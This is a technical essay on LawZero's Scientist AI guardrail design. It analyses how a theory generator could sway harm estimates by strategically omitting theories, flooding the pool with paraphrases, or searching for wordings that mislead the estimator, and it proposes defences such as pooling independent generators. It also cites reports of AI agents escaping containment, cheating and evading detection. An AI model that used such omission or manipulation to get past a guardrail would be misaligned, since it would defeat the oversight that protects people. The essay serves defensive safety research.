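# Using several independently trained theory generators to guard against strategic omission

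## How a missing theory changes what an AI predictor concludes

Scientist AI is a design for an AI that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true and has no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed it in 2025, and LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded, is now developing it. In this design, a *theory generator* proposes explanations of the observed data, and an *estimator* assigns probabilities to those explanations and to what follows from them. Its intended uses include scientific research and checking other AI systems' actions before they take effect.

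A separate estimator can give a bad theory a low probability, but it may never evaluate a theory that nobody proposed, so a generator could influence the system's conclusions by omitting theories. One possible defence is to collect theories from several separately trained generators, randomised sampling and people, so that no single source determines which theories the estimator evaluates. Researchers have proposed or tested parts of this defence, but no published system appears to combine them.

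### Theories, weights and guardrails

A theory, or hypothesis, is a possible explanation of the data, stated explicitly enough to derive predictions from. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) expresses theories as sets of cause-and-effect statements in ordinary or formal language. It evaluates each theory using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, which requires two numbers per theory.

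A theory's *prior* is its probability before anyone looks at the data. In the 2025 design, the prior depends on the theory's length. Each extra bit needed to write the theory down halves its prior, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The *likelihood* is the probability that the theory gives to the observed data. The theory's *posterior weight* is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all the theories considered. Leaving out a theory changes this sum, and therefore changes the weight of every other theory.

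To answer a question, the estimator takes the answer that each theory implies and averages the answers by posterior weight. For a question about harm:

probability of harm = sum over theories of (posterior weight × probability of harm if that theory is true)

Bengio and colleagues argue that averaging across theories is safer than relying on one. Two theories may explain the data equally well while only one implies that an action is dangerous, and a system that settles on the other will be confidently wrong. Averaging keeps the possibility of harm in the estimate. A *guardrail* then blocks the action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

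### A worked example

In an imaginary example, an AI agent that runs a pumping station proposes to raise the pressure in a water main. The data are small drops in pressure on winter nights, which three theories might explain. The harm in question is a burst main.

| Theory | Relative prior | Likelihood | Relative weight | Posterior weight | Probability of a burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the gauge reads low in the cold | 30 | 0.2 | 6 | 60% | 0.001 |
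| B: a customer draws water at night | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 30% | 0.001 |
| C: the main has a crack | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% | 0.6 |

C fits the data best but starts with a low prior because cracks are rare. The averaged probability of a burst is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0609, or about 6.1 percent. A guardrail with a 1 percent threshold blocks the action.

Now suppose the generator never proposes C. The relative weights of A and B are still 6 and 3, but they now sum to 9, so A has two thirds of the weight and B one third. Both give a burst probability of 0.001, so their weighted average is also 0.001. The estimate is therefore 0.1 percent, and the action passes.

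If the missing theories would have held a share *m* of the posterior weight, omitting them changes the estimate by *m* times the difference between the harm probability under the missing theories and under the remaining ones. In this example, the change is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.001), or about six percentage points. Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the error can't exceed *m*. This limit is reassuring when *m* is far below the threshold, but guardrails against serious harm tend to have low thresholds. Here C would need only about 1.5 percent of the posterior weight to raise the estimate above the threshold, so even a theory that most people would call unlikely can decide the outcome.

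Omission can also raise the estimated risk. If the generator leaves out A and proposes only B and C, the estimate is about 15 percent. A threshold of 10 percent would then block an action that it would have allowed with the full set of theories. A gap in the candidate pool (all the theories that reach the estimator from any source) can therefore block safe actions as well as allow dangerous ones.

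### Strategic omission and honest misses

A generator may fail to propose C through an *honest miss* or through *strategic omission*, and either one changes the predictor's calculation in the same way. An honest miss comes from limited search, data or skill, without regard to the effect. In strategic omission, the generator leaves C out because of how its absence affects later conclusions or decisions.

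A generator can miss a theory without deliberately omitting it. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to a visually impaired person's search for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Altitude stands for probability, and the searcher learns the height of a place only by visiting it. Reasoning from mountains already found helps, but only visiting every spot would guarantee finding them all. Even a perfect generator that drew theories in proportion to their posterior weight would, by chance, fail to produce C in ten draws about 35 percent of the time.

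An honest miss can also be regular enough to remove a whole class of theories every time. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave 26 language models the central puzzle and factual background from recent scientific papers and asked them to propose hypotheses. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the conjecture that the supposed effect does not exist, while human scientists did so more freely. This was most likely an honest miss, since nothing in the result suggests that the models avoided null hypotheses to bring about some outcome.

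Strategic omission can arise without a conscious plan. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a generator and, because customers complain about delays, keeps the one whose guardrail blocks the fewest actions. This selection favors versions that seldom propose alarming theories. Nobody asked for a generator that leaves out cracked pipes, but the developer chose this one because such omissions led to fewer blocked actions. Honest misses follow a different pattern, because limited skill removes theories that are hard to find, whichever way they would move the estimate, whereas this kind of selection removes the theories that would have changed the decision.

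An auditor who checks the proposals one by one will find neither kind of gap. A and B are both clearly stated, and every prior, likelihood and harm probability is correct. The posterior weights add up to 100 percent even when a theory is missing, because the calculation divides by the total for the theories present. Before that division the total is 9 instead of 10, but only someone with an independent estimate of the true total would notice the shortfall.

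### What the generator controls in the 2025 and 2026 designs

The damage an omission does depends on what the generator supplies, which differs between LawZero's designs. In the 2025 version, the generator, there called the world model, produces theories with their weights, and this output is meant to be the full posterior distribution. The estimator, called the inference machine, turns those weighted theories into answers. If the generator omits C, C's 10 percent of the probability is spread over the other theories.

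The missing theory may also affect the estimator's training. Real data are scarce, so Bengio and colleagues propose to train the estimator largely on synthetic examples that the world model generates, and they note that in principle it could learn from those alone. An estimator trained on water mains only through simulations of A and B would have no examples of cracked pipes. It could then give a low probability of a burst even when asked directly, without any list of theories.

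The training method does work against this. The generator is meant to sample each theory in proportion to its prior times its likelihood, and a generator that never produced C would fall short of that target. But training can correct the shortfall only if the search finds C or generalises to it from similar theories, so the altimeter problem applies here too. The authors suggest including existing human theories among the candidates, but say this would not guarantee the discovery of better ones.

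Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the generator a smaller role. They call the generator the Explainer and the estimator the Predictor. The estimator can answer a question directly, giving a probability in one pass through its neural network. Alternatively, the generator can first suggest a few relevant statements whose truth nobody has observed, such as "the main has a crack". The estimator then draws truth values for these statements from its own probabilities, answers the question for each draw, and averages the results. The generator chooses which statements to consider, but the estimator alone determines how probable they are.

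This makes a large difference in principle, because of the law of total probability. For any statement S whatever,

P(burst) = P(S) × P(burst if S) + P(not S) × P(burst if not S)

Suppose S is theory A, that the gauge reads low in the cold, and the generator proposes nothing else. A coherent estimator, one whose probabilities are consistent with each other, gives A a probability of 0.6 and a burst a probability of 0.001 if A is true. If A is false, then B or C must be true, with weights 3 and 1, so the probability of a burst is (3 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.6) ÷ 4, or about 0.151. The average is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.151, which is again 6.1 percent. The estimator counted theory C under "not A" even though the generator never proposed it. The answer would be the same if the generator had proposed any other statement, even an unrelated one.

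An incoherent estimator, however, might consider theory C only when a statement names it. Its burst probability under "not A" might then be 0.1 percent, which would bring the final estimate back down to 0.1 percent. A smaller error would also let the action pass, because the estimate under "not A" only has to fall below about 2.4 percent, an understatement by a factor of about 6.4.

The 2026 design thus relies on coherence to protect against omission, but Bengio and colleagues write that in practice the Predictor will never represent an exactly consistent probability distribution. The generator exists because of this limit. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a way to make computation more efficient, and compare its suggestions to a proof sketch that lets a mathematician judge a conjecture with more confidence than a first glance allows. If its suggestions can improve the estimator's answers,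 withholding one can make an answer worse. Even full coherence would guarantee only that the choice of statements doesn't affect the answer. A coherent estimator can still give C too little probability because its data are poor.

In the 2026 design, the generator also proposes the unobserved statements on which the estimator trains, so the estimator gets less practice on any theory the generator never proposes. A rule narrows this gap by requiring the generator to include a claim among its statements whenever a question involves a record of someone making that claim. For example, if an engineer's report mentions a crack in the main, the generator must propose "the main has a crack". The rule doesn't help with a theory that nobody has written down.

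The 2026 scheme is still an improvement. In the 2025 scheme, an omission can leave every listed number correct apart from the normalisation. In the 2026 scheme, the average includes a term for everything unmentioned, so an omission can do harm only if the estimator outputs a wrong number. Developers can test for wrong numbers, for instance by comparing the answers when they ask the same question directly and through several different sets of statements.

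### Whether only the estimator has to be neutral

In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero researchers Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that only the estimator must be neutral. They say the generator needs freedom to think creatively, and that it does little harm if it sometimes produces misleading or self-serving arguments, provided the system can then evaluate them impartially. They draw on the theory of proof systems in computer science, where a powerful but untrusted prover sends an argument to a limited but trusted verifier. The verifier can use the argument without trusting its source because it checks the steps.

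This reasoning is strong against false or biased proposals. If the generator proposes an elaborate theory in which the cracked main is safe, the theory will be long and have a low prior, which the estimator can report. Bengio and colleagues add that a misleading chain of statements must contain at least one step with a wrong probability, which training penalises.

The analogy with proofs fits omission less well. A generator can show that an action is dangerous by producing theory C, whose weight and harm probability the estimator can then confirm. Showing that an action is safe means establishing that no theory of comparable weight predicts a disaster, which a short list of theories cannot do. An untrusted generator can therefore supply good evidence of danger, but its failure to propose a theory that predicts harm is poor evidence of safety. A guardrail relies on that poor evidence whenever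 it lets an action through. Fornasiere and colleagues also cite research on debate between AI systems, where an opponent has a reason to raise what the first speaker left out. A second generator could play a similar role if the system merges its proposals with those of the first.

The other half of LawZero's case is a requirement on training called *consequence invariance*. Training must not favour one predictor over another because of what happens when people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude any signal that depends on real, predicted or desired consequences from the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the rule for choosing among saved versions. The developer who kept the generator with the fewest blocked actions would violate this requirement. The estimator may still answer questions about consequences, including questions about its own influence.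 Training may correct it for wrong predictions about the future, but may not reward it for bringing about a particular future.

The formal version uses a symmetry that relabels every possible future but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, for example by swapping heads and tails in future coin tosses. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike. One of the paper's examples shows why this hinders steering. A point moves left or right along a line, and the published prediction influences which way it goes. A predictor would have to treat left and right differently to drive the point towards +5 from both sides. If it respects the mirror symmetry, it must pull towards −5 as hard as towards +5, so it cannot favour either target. According to the paper, the symmetry does not prevent steering towards zero, because the mirror leaves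 zero in place.

From this they derive a bound on the chance that training ends in a dangerous estimator, defined as one whose answers raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place:

chance of a dangerous estimator ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous estimators among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C_bad is the factor by which training can multiply that fraction. The authors argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to err on 100 occasions with each of 100 users. If each error had a one in a hundred chance and the errors were independent, the probability of them all would be 10 to the power −20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and the authors call the figure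 illustrative. They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous cases, though they concede that nobody can compute either quantity directly.

Formally, the bound partly covers the generator. In the paper's notation, the estimator's output includes answers that it averages over the generator's statements, so an estimator that becomes dangerous through its generator's omissions counts as dangerous in the bound. But the argument that such cases are rare becomes weaker, because it depends on harm needing thousands of separate errors, and one gap in a generator can produce thousands of errors at once. For example, a generator that never proposes cracked pipes would bias the estimate downwards for every ageing main in a city. The gap still has to coincide with a weakness in the estimator, and the paper's requirement that a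 minimum share of training go to questions about harm should make such weaknesses less common. Whether R_shell stays very small for a generator and an estimator taken together is an open question.

The risk of strategic omission depends heavily on how developers train the generator. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety paper, describes training that rewards only the explanatory power of hypotheses. A generator trained strictly this way would gain nothing from the downstream effect of an omission, so strategic omission could arise only by accident. Yet Fornasiere and colleagues expressly exempt the generator from the high safety standards they set for the estimator. The short-term plan of 2025 departs further from this ideal, because it would build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses.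 Such a model has already learned from human writing and usually from human approval, and LawZero's researchers trace unwanted goals to these two sources. The 2026 estimator, by contrast, does not start from a pretrained language model.

The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, such as missing a theory, that result from too little data or computation. Their separate argument about accuracy addresses these mistakes, but it guarantees correct probabilities only in the limit of enough data and computing power.

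In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) offers a simpler interim rule. He concedes that a predictor of this type may fail to reveal something it has learned, but argues that people can trust its confident answers and should not act when it is unsure whether an action is harmful. This rule works if a missing theory makes the predictor uncertain. In the pumping example, however, leaving out C gives an estimate of 0.1 percent, which looks like confidence that the action is safe. A fully trained estimator would give the correct figure, 6.1 percent, but Bengio's guarantee also holds only as data and computing power grow.

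### Evidence that language models withhold information

There is no direct evidence that theory generators strategically omit theories, and recent evidence of concealment by AI systems is only loosely relevant. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. Bengio and colleagues also cite experiments in which models deceived people, or detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. These findings make it unsafe to assume that a generator built from such a model will propose every relevant theory it could.

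The incidents do not show that any generator has left out a theory because of the effect the omission would have. The agents in them had tasks to complete and tools to act with, and they tried to hide their own conduct. Proposing explanations for data is a different activity, with no obvious equivalent of getting caught. A direct test would hold the data fixed and vary what depends on the answer. Researchers could ask a generator to explain the pressure drops many times, telling it in half of the trials that an action awaits approval, and count how often it proposes the cracked main in each half. A lower count when approval is at stake would point to strategic omission, while an equally low count in both halves would suggest that the generator missed the theory unintentionally.

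## Combining candidates so that one generator cannot keep a theory out

Developers can protect a predictor against omissions without knowing whether the omissions are deliberate. They run several generators on the same question and send the estimator every theory that any of them proposes. If one generator leaves out the cracked main, the estimator still considers it as long as another generator proposes it. The process could run as follows:

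1. Each generator receives the data and proposes theories without access to the other generators' proposals.
2. A translator rewrites every proposal in a common form, such as a short program, so that one procedure can score them all.
3. A filter merges proposals that state the same theory.
4. One estimator gives each remaining theory a prior, a likelihood and a probability of harm.
5. A decision rule uses these numbers to allow or block the action.

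In the first step, each generator runs without access to the others' lists, because a generator given another's list may only produce variations on it, and one list would then guide both searches.

The middle steps already work with a single generator. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) models how people learn concepts from a few examples. A generator proposes a limited number of concepts in ordinary language. A language model translates each concept into a Python program, which is run on the examples to check whether the concept fits them. The system then weights the concepts by their fit and by a prior tuned to human judgments. A translation error can also effectively remove a theory. If a translator turned "the main has a crack" into a program about a slow leak, the theory would stay in the pool but no longer predict a burst.

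### Why the pool has to be a union

Under the union rule, a theory enters the candidate pool if at least one generator proposes it. Suppose three generators propose theory C, the cracked main, with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is the product of the separate chances:

P(C missing) = (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024

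If the three generators miss C independently, all three miss it 2.4 percent of the time, while the best generator alone misses it 20 percent of the time. Independence is probably an optimistic assumption, since generators that learned from similar data tend to have similar gaps. Without it, the three probabilities only show that the chance of all three missing C is between 0 and 20 percent. It would be 20 percent if the two weaker generators missed C every time the strongest one did.

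A designer might admit only theories that at least two of the three generators propose, hoping to keep out nonsense. The table gives the chance that C is missing from the pool under different rules, again assuming the generators miss it independently.

| Rule for admitting C | All three generators look for C | The best generator always omits C |
|---|---|---|
| At least one proposes it | 2.4% | 12% |
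| At least two propose it | 21.2% | 58% |
| All three propose it | 66.4% | 100% |

With a majority rule, three generators do slightly worse than the best one alone. The rule is most likely to exclude unusual theories. If each generator has a 10 percent chance of proposing a theory, the union contains it 27 percent of the time, but a majority proposes it only 2.8 percent of the time. A vote also counts how many generators thought of a theory, which is weak evidence of how well the theory explains the data, and one model can be right when most are wrong. The estimator can deal with absurd theories, which take some computing time but should get almost no weight.

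Averaging the generators' separate conclusions has the same defect as a vote. Suppose seven generators each produce a pool and a harm estimate, and only one proposes C. Six estimates are 0.1 percent and one is 6.1 percent, so the average is 0.96 percent and a guardrail with a 1 percent threshold allows the action. If the system instead merges the seven pools before it calculates the risk, the estimate is 6.1 percent and the guardrail blocks the action.

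### Weighting theories from a mixture of generators

When the pool holds a few distinct theories, the estimator can multiply each prior by its likelihood and add up the results. But this sum gives too little weight to a theory that comes in many versions if the pool holds only some of them. Suppose the generators propose only specific cracks, each with a length and a position, and a thousand such versions share C's relative weight of 1 equally. A pool with A, B and ten of these versions gives cracks a relative weight of only 0.01, and the estimated harm falls to 0.17 percent, because the sum counts only the ten sampled versions instead of all thousand.

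*Importance sampling* corrects for this. It estimates an average over one distribution, here the posterior, from draws that come from another, here the generators' output. The correction, in the account of Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, is to give half the weight to any draw that the sampling procedure produces twice as often as the target distribution would. With several generators, each draw of a theory T gets the weight

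w(T) = prior(T) × likelihood(T) ÷ [n₁q₁(T) + n₂q₂(T) + … + n_J q_J(T)]

Here n₁ is the number of draws from the first generator, q₁(T) is the chance that a single draw from it produces T, and J is the number of generators. The system computes the probability of harm as the weighted average of the draws' harm probabilities.

In the pumping example, suppose one generator makes 100 draws in proportion to the posterior. On average it produces A 60 times, B 30 times and some version of the crack 10 times. The formula gives each draw of A a weight of 6 ÷ 60 = 0.1 and each draw of B a weight of 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1. A particular version of the crack has a relative weight of 0.001 and an expected count of 0.01, so each draw of it also gets 0.1. The ten crack draws together count for 1, which is the right total.

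The estimate stays at 6.1 percent if we add a second generator that makes 100 draws, two thirds of them A and one third B, and never proposes a crack. The extra draws increase the denominators for A and B, so each A or B draw counts for less and their totals stay at 6 and 3. The crack draws keep their weight of 0.1 because the second generator adds nothing to their denominator.

This formula is the *balance heuristic*. It comes from computer graphics, where Veach and Guibas (1995) combined several ways of simulating light in *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering*. One technique suits small lamps and matt surfaces, another suits large lamps and polished surfaces, and a single scene may contain both. Veach's chapter *Multiple Importance Sampling* (1997) shows that no other unbiased way of weighting the same draws can have much lower variance (random error). The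 chapter also states that the method works only if each point that contributes to the answer can be produced by at least one technique. No technique has to cover everything, so a generator can specialise in one kind of theory.

For every theory in the pool, the method needs the probability that each generator would propose it, including the generators that did not. These probabilities are hard to obtain. A language model can compute the probability of an exact sentence, but the same theory can be worded in many ways, and the formula requires the total probability across all of them. Developers would have to approximate that total, for instance by running each generator many times and counting how often it proposes the theory.

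### How a broad generator keeps the weights stable

Importance sampling gives erratic estimates when the generators rarely propose an important theory. Suppose that together they produce C once in 10,000 draws, although its posterior weight is 10 percent. Each draw of C then has an importance weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.0001 = 1,000, compared with an average of 1. In 99 out of 100 runs of 100 draws, C does not appear and the estimate is 0.1 percent. In the remaining run, one draw of C outweighs all the others and the estimate is about 55 percent. The formula is right on average, but it is of little use for deciding on a single action.

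Hesterberg's remedy is a *defensive mixture*, which takes a fixed share λ of the draws from the target distribution itself. If f(T) is the target probability of T and g(T) is its probability under the rest of the mixture, the weight cannot exceed 1 ÷ λ:

f(T) ÷ [λ f(T) + (1 − λ) g(T)] ≤ 1 ÷ λ

If a tenth of the draws come from the target, no weight exceeds 10, whatever the other generators produce. Hesterberg generally takes between a tenth and half of the draws from the target.

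A broad generator can stand in for the true posterior, which nobody can sample directly. If it supplies a share λ of the draws and proposes every theory at least 1/c times as often as the posterior would, no theory's weight exceeds c ÷ λ. Suppose 20 of the 100 draws come from a broad generator that proposes C a tenth of the time. The weight of C falls from 1,000 to about 5, and the chance of missing C falls to 12 percent. With 300 draws, 60 of them from the broad generator, that chance is 0.2 percent. The bound fails for any theory that the broad generator never proposes.

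Hesterberg tested mixtures on a model of oil stocks at an electric utility, where the chance of running out of oil in a three-month winter was about 0.3 percent. A mixture of the target distribution and one that favoured shortages estimated the expected cost of shortages about 27 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. A mixture with a separate component for each combination of months that could cause a shortage was about 238 times as efficient. This is evidence for covering each route to a disaster separately, at least when designers can list the routes in advance. Hesterberg also warns against using a single shortage-favouring distribution without the target. It can undersample some kinds of shortage, and the observed weights may not show this because the simulation may produce no draws of those kinds. Including the target, as a defensive mixture does, easily prevents the problem.

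Adding a poor generator should increase the estimate's variance by only a limited amount. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, extend a result by Owen and Zhou (2000), who added a correction based on each component's probabilities summing to one. With this correction and equal numbers of draws from J components, the variance is at most J times what the best component would achieve alone with the same total number of draws. If four of five generators are useless, five times as many draws make up for them. The result assumes that the target probabilities are known exactly, but an estimator usually has posterior weights only up to an unknown constant, so the bound is only a guide here.

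He and Owen also use a first round of draws to identify the useful components, then draw more from those. In a test on rare events with 109 components, this was about 25 times as efficient as drawing equally from each. They still gave every component at least a tenth of an equal share. A similar minimum would keep a theory pool from dropping a generator just because its proposals rarely matter.

The best sampling plan differs from the posterior. Hesterberg shows that when weights must add up to 1, as they do here, the ideal share of draws for an outcome is proportional to its probability times the distance of its value from the average. In the pumping example, half of all draws should be C, although C has only a tenth of the posterior probability. Zhou (2025), in *From Minimax Optimal Importance Sampling to Uniformly Ergodic Importance-tempered MCMC*, reaches a related result without assuming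 a particular question. If one item has more than half the target probability, as theory A does at 60 percent, the sampling plan with the best worst-case performance draws it less often than that probability. A generator that produces alarming possibilities disproportionately often is therefore useful, provided the weights correct for this.

### Flooding the pool with copies

A generator that cannot keep a theory out of the pool can still dilute it by adding many copies of another theory. Suppose the pool contains theory A 98 times and theories B and C once each. Most of the copies of A could come from one generator trying to dilute C, or from many generators finding the obvious explanation.

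| How the system combines the 100 entries | Estimated harm | Decision at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over entries | 0.7% | Allow |
| Weighted sum with duplicates left in | 0.2% | Allow |
| Weighted sum after removing duplicates | 6.1% | Block |

The plain average is (99 × 0.001 + 0.6) ÷ 100. In the weighted sum, the copies of A have a relative weight of 98 × 6 = 588, against 3 for B and 1 for C. Weighting by plausibility makes the flood more effective, because each copy of a plausible theory adds the theory's full weight again. Eleven copies of A are enough to push the weighted estimate below 1 percent, while 65 are required to push the plain average that low.

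Removing duplicates fixes the plain sum, but in importance sampling it would give A too little weight, because the denominator already accounts for how often a generator produces A. A system therefore has to choose one method or the other. Flooding can also use up the estimator's time. If the estimator can score only 50 theories, the filter should remove duplicates first, and each generator should then get its own quota of places.

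Paraphrases are harder to find than exact copies. "The gauge reads low in the cold", "frost makes the sensor under-report" and "no water is missing, the instrument drifts in winter" all state theory A. If the system treats them as three theories, A counts three times. Importance sampling does not help if the system computes each sentence's probability separately, because each wording is then rare and its weight has a small denominator. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the 2026 design, where theories are causal programs. Many differently written programs describe the same model, and the paper says the system must learn to recognise when they do. Some pairs are indistinguishable in principle, such as a program in which mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds and one in which mass in pounds determines mass in kilograms.

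One possible test uses the estimator's probabilities. If each statement is almost certain given the other, they probably express the same theory. The filter must compare what the theories predict about the proposed action as well as how well they fit past data. A and C both predict pressure drops on winter nights, so a filter that used only past data could merge them and delete C.

A filter can reduce the damage from wrong merges by sharing weight among entries instead of deleting them. It keeps every wording but divides one theory's prior among them, so 98 wordings of A together count as one A. If it wrongly groups C with a single copy of A, each gets half its proper prior and the estimate is 4.7 percent, still high enough to block the action. Deleting C would have given an estimate of 0.1 percent. The protection weakens as the group grows, and the estimate falls to 0.17 percent when the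 group has 98 wordings of A and one of C.

The 2026 design is less exposed to flooding, because its generator supplies statements and the estimator determines how they relate. A coherent estimator that has taken "the gauge reads low in the cold" as true gives any paraphrase of it a probability of 1, so the repetition changes nothing. An incoherent estimator might still treat repetition as evidence, and a long list of paraphrases could crowd out the statement about the crack.

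### Averaging or acting on the worst plausible theory

The decision rule used so far averages harm over theories. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) examine a more cautious alternative. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, and one of which is correct. Averaging amounts to a vote on the danger, which the correct member may lose. To be sure it does not underestimate the risk, the committee has to adopt the highest harm probability that any member gives. Real theories differ in plausibility, so the paper develops two rules that take this into account.

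One rule selects the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, then uses that theory's harm probability as the estimate. In the pumping example, the products are 0.0006 for A, 0.0003 for B and 0.06 for C, so the rule selects C and estimates the risk at 60 percent. The paper proves that, with enough independent observations from the same source, the estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

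The other rule does not need independent observations. It ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. C has 10 percent of the total weight and ranks last. If α is 0.05, the rule keeps C and the estimate is 60 percent. If α is 0.2, the rule drops C and the estimate is 0.1 percent.

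The guarantee for this rule requires a very small α. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the estimate never falls below the true risk at any step. If A, B and C were the only possible theories, C's prior would be 2 ÷ 42, or about 4.8 percent. Being 95 percent sure of not underestimating the risk if C is true would then require an α below 0.0024. With α that low, many far-fetched theories could pass the test, and any of them could block an action.

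Bengio and colleagues measured this drawback in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns and learns which ones give high rewards, but a reward above a fixed limit causes an explosion that ends the game. Over 10,000 games per setting, the rule with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, it performed much like averaging, with sometimes more and sometimes fewer explosions. The rule based on the largest product was about as restrictive as the one with a very small α, although the game violated its assumptions.

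Adding generators makes this over-caution worse. Suppose C is not in the pool, but a generator proposes theory D, that nearby digging has weakened the pipe's supports. D has 1 percent of the posterior weight and implies a 50 percent chance of a burst. Averaging limits each theory's influence to its posterior weight, so it puts the chance of a burst at 0.6 percent and allows the action. The worst-case rule with α at 0.005 puts it at 50 percent and blocks the action. Each added generator is another source of theories like D, and under the worst-case rule any generator can block an action by proposing one alarming theory that the estimator gives enough weight.

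Averaging can be more cautious than the worst-case rule. A theory with 4 percent of the weight and a 50 percent harm probability raises the average to at least 2 percent, enough to block the action, but a worst-case rule with α at 0.05 leaves it out. Duplicates also affect the rules differently. With α at 0.05, the worst-case rule excludes C if there are three copies of A, because C then has only 1/22 of the total weight. The largest-product rule still selects C however many copies of A there are, because it compares single entries. It fails if the generators split C into more than a hundred equal versions, because each version's product is then smaller than A's.

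Averaging with a low threshold seems the better default for a pool with many contributors. A worst-case rule makes sense where the harm is irreversible and refusing has little downside. Neither rule can use a theory that no generator proposed. The 2024 proofs assume that the true theory is among those the system considers, and a union of generators makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

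### The shared estimator as a weak point

The same estimator weights every theory in the pool, so an error there affects proposals from all the generators. If it gives C about a seventh of its proper weight, the harm estimate falls to roughly 1 percent. Any lower weight lets the action pass, even if every generator proposed C.

The estimator's errors limit what extra generators can achieve. Suppose the generators all miss a dangerous theory 2.4 percent of the time, and the estimator badly underrates 10 percent of the dangerous theories it receives. If these failures are independent, the system overlooks about 12 percent of dangerous theories. Perfect generators would only reduce that to 10 percent.

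More generators also give the estimator more chances to make a mistake. Without omitting C, a generator can undermine it by proposing one false, harmless theory that the estimator overrates. That theory would need nearly six times the combined weight of A, B and C to push the average below 1 percent. A good, honest estimator should rarely make so large an error, but a generator that tries thousands of wordings can search for one that causes it. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists a similar problem as unsolved. Neural networks can fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them, and an agent might learn to find loopholes in the network that estimates its risk.

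Training can also make the estimator dependent on one generator. If it was trained only on material from a generator that never mentioned cracks, it could underrate C even when a different generator proposed it later. The estimator therefore has to be trained, as well as used, on the union of theories from every source.

A second, separately trained estimator would reduce the risk of a shared error. The guardrail could block an action if either estimator put the harm above the threshold, so a dangerous action would pass only if both underestimated its harm. But a false alarm from either estimator would also block an action, and estimators trained on the same data might make the same mistakes. Bengio and colleagues prove LawZero's safety theorem for a single Predictor and leave open whether safety holds when several interact.

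## Training generators so that they miss different theories

The union rule fails when every generator misses the same theory, so its value depends on how often their misses coincide. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about safety measures in general: ten measures that always fail on the same occasions protect no better than one. How often generators miss the same theories depends largely on how developers train them.

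### Why separately trained generators share misses

The makers of some aircraft and railway signals guard against software bugs by running two or more programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that such programs tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams work independently, because some inputs are harder than others for every team. The same mathematics applies to theory generators, with a theory in place of an input and a miss in place of a failure.

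The *difficulty* of a theory, written θ, is the chance that a randomly drawn generator misses it, where the draw is from all the generators that one training method could have produced. Two generators drawn independently both miss a given theory with probability θ × θ. Averaging over theories gives

P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two generators trained the same way missed theories independently, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen theory would be the square of the mean miss rate. The actual chance also includes the variance of the miss rate across theories, which is positive unless all theories are equally hard.

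Suppose a generator has a 0.05 probability of missing each theory in one group, which makes up 90 percent of theories, and a 0.95 probability of missing each of the rest. On average, a generator then misses 14 percent of theories.

| Generators in the pool | All miss, if misses were independent | All miss, given the varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 8.6% |
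| 10 | less than 0.000001% | 6.0% |

With three generators, assuming independence understates the share of theories that all of them miss by a factor of about 30. Getting that share below 1 percent takes 45 generators instead of the three that independence would imply, because one miss is evidence that a theory is hard. When one generator misses a theory, the theory has a 68 percent chance of belonging to the hard group, so a second generator misses it 66 percent of the time. If both miss it, a third misses it 93 percent of the time.

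Good generators still have this problem, because the variance of difficulty matters as well as its average. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five such programs voting on the answer fail about a hundred times less often, but the improvement would be more than a hundred thousand times if their failures were independent.

The average also depends on which theories it covers. If half of the theories that would change a guardrail's decision are hard, three generators all miss the same 43 percent of these decision-changing theories, compared with only 8.6 percent of theories overall.

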